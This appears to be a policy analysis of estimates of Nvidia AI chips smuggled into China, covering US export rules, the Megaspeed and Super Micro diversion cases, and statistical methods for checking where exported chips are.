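| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

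The three estimates share methods and sources, so they are not independent. Besides borrowing the 2024 figure, ChinaTalk ran a simulation for 2025 similar to the one by Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI reused their numbers of sellers and sales per seller. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both relied on the Financial Times report and the Super Micro case for 2025. Epoch AI's diversion estimate is the part of its work that relies least on the earlier models, but its detection rate is poorly supported.

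ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both use Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, but they convert it to H100e differently. ChinaTalk counted the chips as 140,000 H100e, reasoning that smugglers would choose the best chips available. In the original model, about a third of the chips were A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's speed, and Epoch AI converts the figure to 103,000 H100e. Epoch AI's conversion would make ChinaTalk's total about 415,000 H100e.

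Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, averaging 1.7 H100e each, while ChinaTalk estimates 216,000, averaging 1.4 H100e. Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells. Its more powerful mix of chips explains roughly 40% of the difference between the two estimates of total smuggled computing power that year.

These models cannot show whether a particular enforcement measure worked. Epoch AI produced its quarterly figures for 2024 by dividing the annual estimate in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, so a drop in smuggling after a raid that year would not appear in them.

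Trade statistics are a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price in the Super Micro case, about $18,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100e through this route alone, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. Grey-market prices are often higher, which would reduce the number.

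The gap may also have an innocent explanation. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that China records imports by country of manufacture, while exporters record the next destination. If a Malaysian factory sends an ordinary server to China through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Nanos and colleagues nevertheless consider the discrepancies across Asia too large, and the implied price per server too high, for ordinary trade. Using data that their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to clients, they conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts of data centre power per H100, that would be at least 1.1 million H100e. They published the figure in December 2026, so it probably covers most of 2026 as well and does not necessarily contradict Epoch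 AI's median for the end of 2025.

### Measuring the detection rate

Ecologists have a method for estimating populations that they cannot count, known as capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If a fifth of the second sample carries marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. For smuggling, two independently compiled lists of shipments can take the place of the two catches:

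N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here N is the true number of shipments, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers on the two lists, and m is the number on both. The detection rate of the first list is m ÷ n₂, the share of shipments on the second list that are also on the first.

In an invented example, journalists have identified 40 shipments and analysts working from customs records have identified 30, with 12 on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100 shipments, of which the two groups together found 58. A standard approximation puts the 90% range at about 70 to 125 shipments, which is far narrower than any published range for smuggling. The estimate is unstable when there are few matches. With only three, it would be 400, and one more match would cut it to 300.

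Both lists must cover the same period and the same kind of shipment, and the analyst must be able to recognise a shipment that appears on both. Matching shipments is difficult when a source calls a broker only "William" or an indictment refers to "Company-1"; serial numbers would solve this problem. Appearing on one list must also not affect a shipment's chance of appearing on the other. In practice, journalists follow up indictments and investigators follow up news reports, which creates extra matches and makes the estimate of N too low. Large schemes also lower the estimate, because they are easier for everyone to find. Reporters who avoid stories that a rival has already published raise it.

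The formula estimates the number of shipments rather than chips, so an analyst would have to apply it separately to large and small schemes and multiply each result by a typical size. There may never be enough cases to do this for the largest schemes. Two schemes account for most of Epoch AI's database, and two cases are too few to infer much about a population with any statistical method.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, published a candidate for the second list in September 2026. It searched trade data and Chinese government records and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. The 50 shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, so the average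 shipment was worth about as much as one eight-chip server. If none of them belonged to a case in Epoch AI's database, the detection rate for shipments of this size would probably be below 6%. That estimate could not be extended to billion-dollar schemes, and it assumes the shipments are unrelated, although a few smugglers may have sent many of them. Megaspeed is in both sources, but C4ADS took that case from press reports, so it does not count as a match.

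Epoch AI set its detection rate higher than the rates for some other illicit trades because one arrest can uncover years of past deliveries. In a hypothetical case, a smuggler sends a shipment every month, and each has a 5% chance of being discovered. The chance of at least one discovery within two years is 71%. If a discovery always led investigators to records of all the shipments, the detection rate for such smugglers would be about 71%, compared with 5% for those who send a single shipment.

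Past shipments also become known slowly. BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the suspected front company long before prosecutors made the allegations public. Estimators could record how the known total of chips smuggled in 2024 grows with each later case. Insurers use this method to estimate claims for accidents not yet reported. If the total levels off after three or four years, investigators have found most of what their methods can find. The total would still omit chips moved by smugglers they could never catch, so the method gives only a lower limit.

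Seized records can also serve as the second list in a capture-recapture estimate. If a broker's ledger names 20 suppliers and investigators already knew of five of them, the detection rate for suppliers of that kind is about 25%. This rate is only a rough guide, because a broker who was caught may have dealt with unusually careless partners.

### Why more prosecutions may not narrow the range

Suppose prosecutors reveal a new case involving 50,000 H100e. After the general discount, 40,000 remain. The case adds 50,000 to the estimated total at a detection rate of 80%, 160,000 at 25%, and 400,000 at 10%. The top of the range rises much more than the bottom, so the range widens in absolute terms. The ratio between its ends hardly changes, because it depends mainly on the detection rate.

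News of the Super Micro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Later reports could move Epoch AI's estimate in either direction. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a report in The Information that a single network moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, more than Epoch AI's whole database contains, although it is unclear how many of these Megaspeed had bought. Grunewald also notes that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Removing Megaspeed from the database would lower the hand calculation at a 25% detection rate from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e.

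A new case may mean that smugglers are moving more chips than the estimator thought, in which case the estimated total should rise. It may also mean that investigators have become better at finding smuggled chips, in which case the detection rate should rise and the total may stay the same. An estimator who adds the case without changing the detection rate assumes the first explanation without evidence.

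A conviction helps set the lower end of the range because it turns an allegation into a proven number of chips. Estimating the upper end requires knowing how hard investigators looked and how often they found nothing. If BIS doubled the number of companies it investigated and uncovered few new schemes, a detection rate of 10% would be hard to defend. Estimators could draw that conclusion only if BIS published the number of investigations and how it chose the companies, as well as the cases that ended in charges.

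## Writing export rules that leave a record

Investigators usually learn of diverted chips months or years after the sale. Export rules can produce a record sooner, because a company that wants to export lawfully may have to tell the government what it is selling and to whom. How much the government learns depends on the type of rule.

### What each type of rule records

An exporter applying for a licence describes a planned export, stating the chip model, quantity, value, buyer, intermediaries, end user and intended use. US export licences usually last four years, and the exporter may ship fewer chips than BIS approved, or none. The sum of approved quantities is therefore an upper limit on licensed exports, and officials need shipping records to find out how many chips left the country.

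A licence exception allows exports without an application if the sale meets published conditions. Only some exceptions require the exporter to notify the government. In its April 2024 rules, BIS required notice before exporters sent certain advanced chips to China under one exception. Another exception let exporters send specified chips to a different group of countries, and let companies in China transfer them to each other, without notifying BIS. BIS could therefore have a record of a chip's arrival in China but not of its resale there.

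Reports made after shipment also vary in detail. The December 2025 version of BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification* requires exporters of some sensitive goods to report twice a year, giving only the class of item, the number of units and the destination country. For high-performance computers going to certain countries, exporters must report by the end of the following month and include the serial numbers and the end user's name and address. Officials can calculate a national total from the first kind of report. With serial numbers, they can also check whether a chip found in China is one that an exporter declared for Malaysia.

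| Type of rule | Quantity | Buyer | Location | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Maximum the exporter may ship | Named | Declared address | Actual shipments and later moves |
| Exception with detailed reports | Units shipped | Named | Declared address | Later moves |
| Exception with summary reports | Units shipped | Unknown | Country only | Who has the chips |
| Exception without reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The whole trade, unless the seller publishes figures |
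| Ban | No lawful sales | None | None | All smuggled chips |

A US export ban is often a licence requirement with a presumption of denial, which means that BIS will normally refuse applications. Few exporters apply, so officials have no list of would-be buyers.

Most of these records stay inside the government, because US law generally prevents officials from publishing what exporters put in licence applications. A licensing system can therefore make BIS's estimate much more accurate without improving outside estimates.

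### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025 and known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have come close to providing a worldwide account of new AI chips. It extended the licence requirement to all destinations, with exceptions and authorisations for buyers BIS considered low-risk. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, while exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely blocked. Most other countries each received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

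Large cloud companies from the United States and allied countries could build beyond these quotas with BIS approval, but could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies would have had to count their chips by country to comply, and BIS would have needed a running total for each quota. These figures would have covered most large additions to national stocks outside China, but not the chips already in place.

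The rule would have recorded small purchases less reliably. Purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP a year fell under a low-volume exception and did not count towards a country's quota. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, the limit applied to each recipient's purchases from all exporters combined, the recipient had to certify its eligibility before shipment, and exporters could not use the exception for sales through distributors. An exporter would have known only about its own sales, so the check would have depended heavily on the buyer's honesty. Thirty shell companies each buying the maximum could have obtained 807 million TPP in one year, more than a country's entire three-year quota.

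Companies were due to start complying in May 2025. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so the worldwide account never existed.

In the meantime, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, even if the buyer was outside China (the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*). The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the new worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, it was unclear whether the requirement had lapsed too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*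 (2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS said the requirement still applied.

Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for as long as 18 months, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), although Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap. Any such purchases would be missing from licence records even if neither buyer nor seller tried to hide them. An estimator who assumes all unlicensed chips were smuggled into China would also misclassify them, because chips that stayed in a Malaysian data centre count towards China's stock by ownership but not by location.

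### The H200 licences

BIS attached unusually detailed conditions to sales of the H200 to China. In January 2026, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (BIS, 2026). The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Blackwell data centre chips such as the B200 exceed both.

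An exporter must certify that the sales will not leave American customers short of chips or use factory capacity needed to supply them. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory must test the product in the United States (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). Applicants must also list remote end users, meaning customers who would use the chips over a network. BIS could therefore learn who owns the chips and also who rents them, which most licence records do not show.

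The cap on shipments to China, at half of those to American users, can help outside estimators check reports of chip stocks without seeing the licences. Nvidia's revenue suggests that about 80,000 H200s had been delivered by late October, and AsiaOne's unnamed sources say another 600,000 are in storage in Hong Kong. If Nvidia shipped all 680,000 under the licences, it must have shipped at least 1.36 million to American users. Estimators could compare that figure with Nvidia's American sales, and a large shortfall would suggest that the report of chips stored in Hong Kong is wrong.

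The chips in Hong Kong also show how a good export record can give the wrong figure for the working stock. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If the storage report is right, American records could show 680,000 H200s exported to China when mainland data centres had received about 80,000. Beijing, which was withholding import approval, would have the more useful record. To estimate the working stock, an analyst has to count separately the chips that BIS licensed, Nvidia shipped, Chinese customs admitted and buyers installed.

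### The rule of November 2026

BIS returned to licensing by country on 19 November 2026, when it published an interim final rule that took effect immediately. The rule applies while BIS collects comments, until 19 January 2027, and decides whether to change it. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide these companies with a significant amount of computing power. The rule also limits how chip factories can show that an advanced design does not need a licence. It removes the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and restores earlier requirements for several groups of countries.

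The new rule adds five countries where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporting advanced chips to any of them, or transferring the chips within one of them, now requires a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other senior officials. India is not on the list, so smugglers may move more of their business there. C4ADS has already traced some shipments of restricted chips through the country.

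Under the rule, buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States do not need a licence in the five countries if "certain reporting requirements" are met. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report the transaction. BIS publishes instructions on its website for what it calls an exclusion note, and warns that they may change. An estimator comparing reports from different quarters should therefore keep each version of the instructions, because the effect of a new definition or deadline could be mistaken for a change in trade.

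If BIS asks only for quantities and countries, it can calculate how much computing power American companies add in Malaysia. If it also asks for serial numbers and data centre addresses, as it does for some high-performance computers, inspectors can check individual chips. Either way, the exporter has a good reason to report, because a sale without a report needs a licence.

In principle, BIS will now have a record of every advanced chip sold lawfully into the five countries, from either a licence or a report. BIS would also need to know who uses the chips. ByteDance, for example, uses an Oracle cluster in Johor. A new delivery to Oracle there would qualify for the exclusion as a sale to an American company, but a report naming only Oracle would leave out the Chinese user.

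The records also begin too late to give a total. They cover only chips that companies buy or transfer after 19 November, so chips that stay with the same owner in the same country do not appear. If BIS records 200,000 H100e entering Malaysia in 2027, it will know how much was added that year but not how much was already there. To get a total, it would need a one-off inventory of the existing stock.

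Anyone comparing trade before and after the rule needs to know when each provision took effect. The rule's 90-day period is for data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions. A fall in exports to Malaysia in December could therefore be an effect of the rule, but it could also mean that buyers had rushed to take delivery before November or that licence applications were waiting for a decision.

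The United States has loosened its controls elsewhere. In July 2026, BIS approved the United Arab Emirates government and certain companies to receive AI chips there without individual licences. BIS did not mention a reporting condition in the announcement. Without one, sales that it could previously count from licences would become harder to count, even though they would all be legal.

### When a ban moves purchases out of sight

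Banning sales to a country reduces the lawful part of its stock, but some buyers may turn to smugglers, and smuggled volumes are much harder to estimate. The width of ChinaTalk's 90% range for legal purchases is 38% of its central estimate, while the width of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is about twice its median. Per unit of computing power, the estimate for smuggled chips is therefore about five times as uncertain.

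Suppose a ban stops legal purchases of 100,000 H100e, and the errors stay in proportion to the volumes.

| Purchases that move to smuggling | Fall in the stock (H100e) | Width of the 90% range before | Width of the 90% range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 38,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 80,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 38,000 | 99,000 |

The estimate becomes less certain once more than about a fifth of purchases move to smuggling. The threshold is lower for a chip that Nvidia made only for China, because the company's accounts show its legal sales more precisely. If the range for such a chip were only a tenth as wide as the central estimate, a shift of 5% would be enough. Even in the last row of the table, the country ends up with half as much additional computing power as it would have bought legally. A government that mainly wants to limit the stock could reasonably accept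 the wider range, but one that needs an accurate baseline for an agreement might not.

The restriction of the H20 from April to July 2025 is the closest thing to a test. Before April, exporters did not need a licence for the H20, and estimators could follow sales through Nvidia's accounts. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in about three months after sales stopped, and some analysts took this as evidence that the H20 restriction had driven buyers to smugglers.

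Nvidia had expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the quarter that ended in late July. At an assumed price of $12,000, that is about 670,000 chips, or 100,000 H100e at the usual conversion of 0.15 H100e per chip. At the price in the Super Micro case, about $18,000 per H100e, $1 billion would buy about 56,000 H100e. The smuggled chips could therefore have replaced more than half of the lost H20s, measured by arithmetic speed.

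The result changes when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models. If all the smuggled chips were B200s, there would have been about 22,000 of them, each with twice the bandwidth of an H20, and they would have supplied only about 7% of the bandwidth China lost. Buyers who wanted H20s for inference evidently did not replace most of them through the smuggling the newspaper found. Many of the smuggled chips probably went to companies that wanted them for training and would not have settled for an H20.

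Other things changed that spring. Nvidia was producing more Blackwell chips, so smugglers had a new and much better product to sell. Chinese demand for AI had risen after the success of DeepSeek's models in January. Some servers that arrived in May may have been ordered before April, in which case the H20 restriction could not have prompted those orders. Reporters were also looking for smuggling because Washington had just tightened its controls, and nobody has a comparable figure for the preceding three months.

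Epoch AI's estimate includes an allowance for larger dealers in those months that is based partly on the Financial Times report, so a rise in the estimate is not separate evidence that smuggling rose.

Grey-market prices would be better evidence. If buyers turned to smugglers because they could not get H20s, the premium for smuggled chips should have risen after April and fallen when Washington allowed sales again in July. If smugglers had more Blackwells to sell, the premium should have fallen from the start. Analysts would have to compare the same chip model over time, since prices also fall as a product ages. The July reversal is an imperfect test of volumes because Beijing soon discouraged companies from buying the H20.

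On this evidence, the H20 restriction may have increased smuggling, but it could explain at most $1 billion of the reported trade. It probably explains much less, because dealers were already selling restricted chips in 2024, when the H20 was freely available.

Legal sales add to China's stock, although supporters argue that they would also draw buyers away from smugglers and make the stock easier to count. Even if legal H200s ended smuggling on the scale of Epoch AI's median for 2025, China would still end up with more computing power if legal sales exceeded 480,000 chips a year. More H200s than that are reportedly already waiting in Hong Kong. Some smuggling would also continue, because about half of the chips in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate are Blackwells, which buyers in China cannot lawfully get from Nvidia.

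Restricting chip sales and counting chips conflict less in third countries. Washington can require a report on each chip sold in Malaysia without allowing any more sales to China. The reports would help locate chips that later go missing, but legitimate buyers and sellers would bear most of the cost.

### Objections from exporters and governments

The American chip industry objected to that burden when BIS proposed worldwide licensing. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) criticised the Diffusion Rule's complexity and called parts of it impractical. Exporters had to determine a buyer's location, its parent company's headquarters, its past purchases and the remaining quota before they could ship. Some of that complexity made for better records, since a scheme with fewer distinctions between buyers would have recorded less about them. But a report after each sale provides much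 of the same information without making the buyer wait for approval.

Nvidia has also long argued that strict rules will lead foreign customers to choose Chinese suppliers. If a Malaysian company buys Huawei chips to avoid needing an American licence, the purchase won't appear in American records. How often this would happen depends on whether Huawei has enough chips to export, and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory makes large exports unlikely for now.

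Allied governments had a different complaint about the Diffusion Rule. In January 2025, the European Commission objected that the rule restricted some EU members and not others, although chips can move freely within the EU's single market. This free movement would also have made the national totals unreliable, because a record of a sale to Germany is weak evidence that the chip stayed there.

Singapore is reviewing the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Soon after the rule took effect, Malaysia requested a list of Nvidia's customers, information that governments in its position lack. BIS will collect the names of many of those customers through licences and reports, but Malaysian officials can use them only if Washington shares them. The rule also includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion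 may face import restrictions or tighter export controls, so Malaysia could be penalised for trade that is visible to Washington but not to its own officials.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence of diversion and for leaving unclear how it will measure success. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS also gave no estimate of how much computing power restricted users obtain remotely. These are serious omissions for a rule that BIS issued under pressure over smuggling. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to show that it was acting after reports that it had ignored the smuggling.

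BIS could answer part of this criticism by publishing quarterly totals for each country: the computing power it licensed, the amount exporters shipped under those licences, and the amount they reported under the exclusion for American companies. For countries with only one or two large buyers, BIS might have to delay or round the figures to protect those buyers' business plans. Outside estimators could still use the figures instead of guessing how much computing power was traded lawfully.

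## Checking that exported chips are where the records say

An export record shows where a buyer promised to put a chip, but the chip can be moved soon after it arrives, so someone has to check later. Officials or auditors can make an end-use check, which is a visit to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as declared. The owner can count its own chips and sign a statement. Chips can also respond to signals that reveal roughly where they are. People made visits and counts in the two largest alleged smuggling cases, but the whereabouts of tens of thousands of chips are still in dispute.

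### Megaspeed and the 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, rents out Nvidia hardware in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its clients include Alibaba. Thairath Online reports that the company imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. According to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, Nvidia gave US officials a count that was 50,000 lower, which makes it about 86,000.

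Published accounts differ on what Nvidia counted. Stanciuc describes the lower figure as chips sold to Megaspeed through Nvidia's hardware partners. Bloomberg's earlier summary, which appears in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, compares the imports with what Nvidia saw when it checked the data centres. If Nvidia counted sales, the gap means Megaspeed obtained 50,000 chips from sellers missing from Nvidia's list, but it does not show where any chip is now. If Nvidia counted chips on site, its staff did not see 50,000 of them. That would be closer to evidence of diversion, though it has several other possible explanations.

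| Possible explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The chips were in a warehouse, waiting for a data centre | Serial numbers read at the warehouse |
| They arrived after Nvidia counted | The dates of both counts |
| Customs data include some chips twice, once in each country | Records of shipments between Malaysia and Indonesia |
| Megaspeed lawfully sold or moved them elsewhere | Contracts and the other country's import records |
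| Someone sent them to China | Serial numbers found in China |

Timing could explain part of the gap. Megaspeed received at least 17,544 GB300s, a recent Nvidia model, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records that Stanciuc cites. If Nvidia counted before then, these chips account for 35% of the difference. But Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has since sent only parts and replacements, with the Commerce Department's permission. Either another seller supplied the GB300s or the ban did not work.

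Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and that they held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips were there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would settle most of the questions in the table if it listed serial numbers and let outsiders check a sample, but not if it gave only a total.

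BIS also inspected a Malaysian site in late 2024, which increased US officials' concerns, Tom's Hardware reports. Commerce officials and Singaporean law enforcement made an end-use check in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. On 23 November 2026, BIS added the company to its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to supply it and will normally not get one. The GB300s arrived during the 17 months between the end-use check and the listing.

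On 8 December 2026, prosecutors tied Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. They allege that Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, used companies he controlled to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The servers in that charge may not contain the chips missing from Nvidia's count, because if Shao's companies placed the orders, some of the servers may never have appeared among Megaspeed's imports.

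The new charge also affects estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI's database lists Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so adding them together would double-count any servers that belong to both. Estimators should check for such an overlap first.

One server system with 72 Blackwell chips is better evidence of diversion than the gap of 50,000, because its declared destination and actual location are both known. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that the system was installed in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, its Taiwanese manufacturer, traced the serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to *Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in Shanghai* (Faisal, 2026). Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

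### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which sells servers to a cloud company or a dealer, which may sell them again. If each of three sellers in a row passes on accurate records for 95% of the chips, Nvidia can trace only 86% of them.

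Gigabyte's experience suggests that sellers can trace more than they routinely do. The company announced its result three days after Bloomberg's report, so it already had the shipping record and needed only a serial number from Shanghai to compare with it. Nvidia also knew enough about Megaspeed to ban it. According to Fortune's headline on the hearing, Huang said the reason was that Megaspeed would not open some boxes.

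That explanation is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's earlier statements. If Megaspeed refused to open boxes in or before June 2025, either Nvidia's staff looked inside them later or the November assurance that everything was in place did not cover them. Nvidia also said in November that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no, although by its current account the ban was already five months old. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia's general counsel told a White House official on a call that the company had stopped dealing with Megaspeed because of bad publicity, according to a person familiar with the call whom Stanciuc cites.

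Huang acknowledged a romantic relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which continued after the ban. The December charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement in smuggling, but the episode is a reason not to treat a seller's statement about its own customer as an independent check. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology without "perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

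### Super Micro and the audit that counted substitutes

Inspecting a warehouse helps only if the inspectors can tell real servers from fakes. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, which concerns a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that in August 2025 the conspirators showed Super Micro's own auditors non-working substitutes, after the real servers had gone to China.

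The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 17,000 chips. If the allegation is true, an estimator who relied on the audit would have counted those chips in Southeast Asia when they were in China. Without the audit, the estimator would have known that their location was uncertain.

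Prosecutors also allege that Sun and others prepared some of the same substitutes for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes the substitutes as a means of passing US inspections, but the Justice Department's March announcement describes only an attempt to pass one, so the company's auditors may have been the only people who accepted the count.

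Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), relaying Reuters, dates the plea to 8 October 2026, while EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sentencing is due on 8 September 2027.

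The plea confirms that a conspiracy existed but not how large it was. The servers that prosecutors explicitly trace to China make up only about a fifth of the total by value, or roughly 29,000 H100e on Epoch AI's conversion. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang and Shao are fugitives, so a court may never test the evidence against them. Until the trial, an estimator can treat the use of this route as established, but the number of chips sent through it is still an allegation.

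### How many places BIS can visit

BIS had a budget of about $191 million for both licensing and enforcement in the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress raised it for 2026. It has roughly a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and in 2025 one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In recent years BIS has completed about 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, covering every kind of controlled export from machine tools to aircraft parts. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects once a year would use about a tenth of that capacity.

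With so few visits available, BIS sends its officers mainly to buyers who look suspicious. This is a sensible way to catch smugglers, but it makes the results a poor measure of how much smuggling occurs overall. Suppose officers visit 40 suspicious buyers and find chips missing at 20 of them. The thousand buyers they didn't visit could have lost no chips or a great many, and we can't tell which from the 50% failure rate.

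### What random checks can establish

Random checks catch fewer smugglers per visit, but their results apply to chips that nobody inspected. Suppose that BIS has a list of all exported AI chips by serial number, draws 300 at random and finds every one in its declared place. If a share *p* of the listed chips were missing, the chance of this clean result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. BIS could then say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the chips were missing. In general, *n* clean checks give an upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n*, and the length of the list hardly matters. For 1 million exported chips, the limit would be 10,000. No current estimate of smuggling has an upper end that rests on anything so solid.

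If three of the 300 chips were missing, the checks would still give a useful estimate of the overall share missing: 1%, with a 90% range of about 0.3% to 2.6%. But 300 checks are unlikely to uncover a particular scheme unless it is very large. They would miss one involving 1,000 of the million chips about three times in four.

The 1% limit assumes that inspectors look for 300 chips drawn one by one from the whole list. These could be in dozens of countries, so inspectors would be tempted to visit a few customers and check many chips at each. That saves travel but weakens the result, because chips with the same owner tend to stay or disappear together. After finding one chip at an honest cloud company, an inspector learns little from finding the next 29. The table assumes customers of equal size.

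| How inspectors find 300 chips | Limit if missing chips are scattered at random | Limit if each customer keeps all its chips or diverts them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chip at each of 300 customers | 1% | 1% |
| 5 chips at each of 60 customers | 1% | 5% |
| 30 chips at each of 10 customers | 1% | 26% |

Real cases fall between the two columns. A correlation, ρ, measures how similar the chips within one customer are, from 0 (scattered at random) to 1 (all or nothing). If inspectors check *m* chips at each customer, *n* checks in total provide about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent checks. With 30 chips per customer and a ρ of only 0.2, the 300 checks are equivalent to 44 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 7%.

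Inspectors would do better to check a few chips at many customers, and a few are usually enough to reveal that some are missing. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, allege that 74 of the 130 servers in one case entered China, according to EconoTimes. If a single buyer was supposed to have all 130, an inspector who asked to see five at random would have had a 99% chance of picking at least one that was gone.

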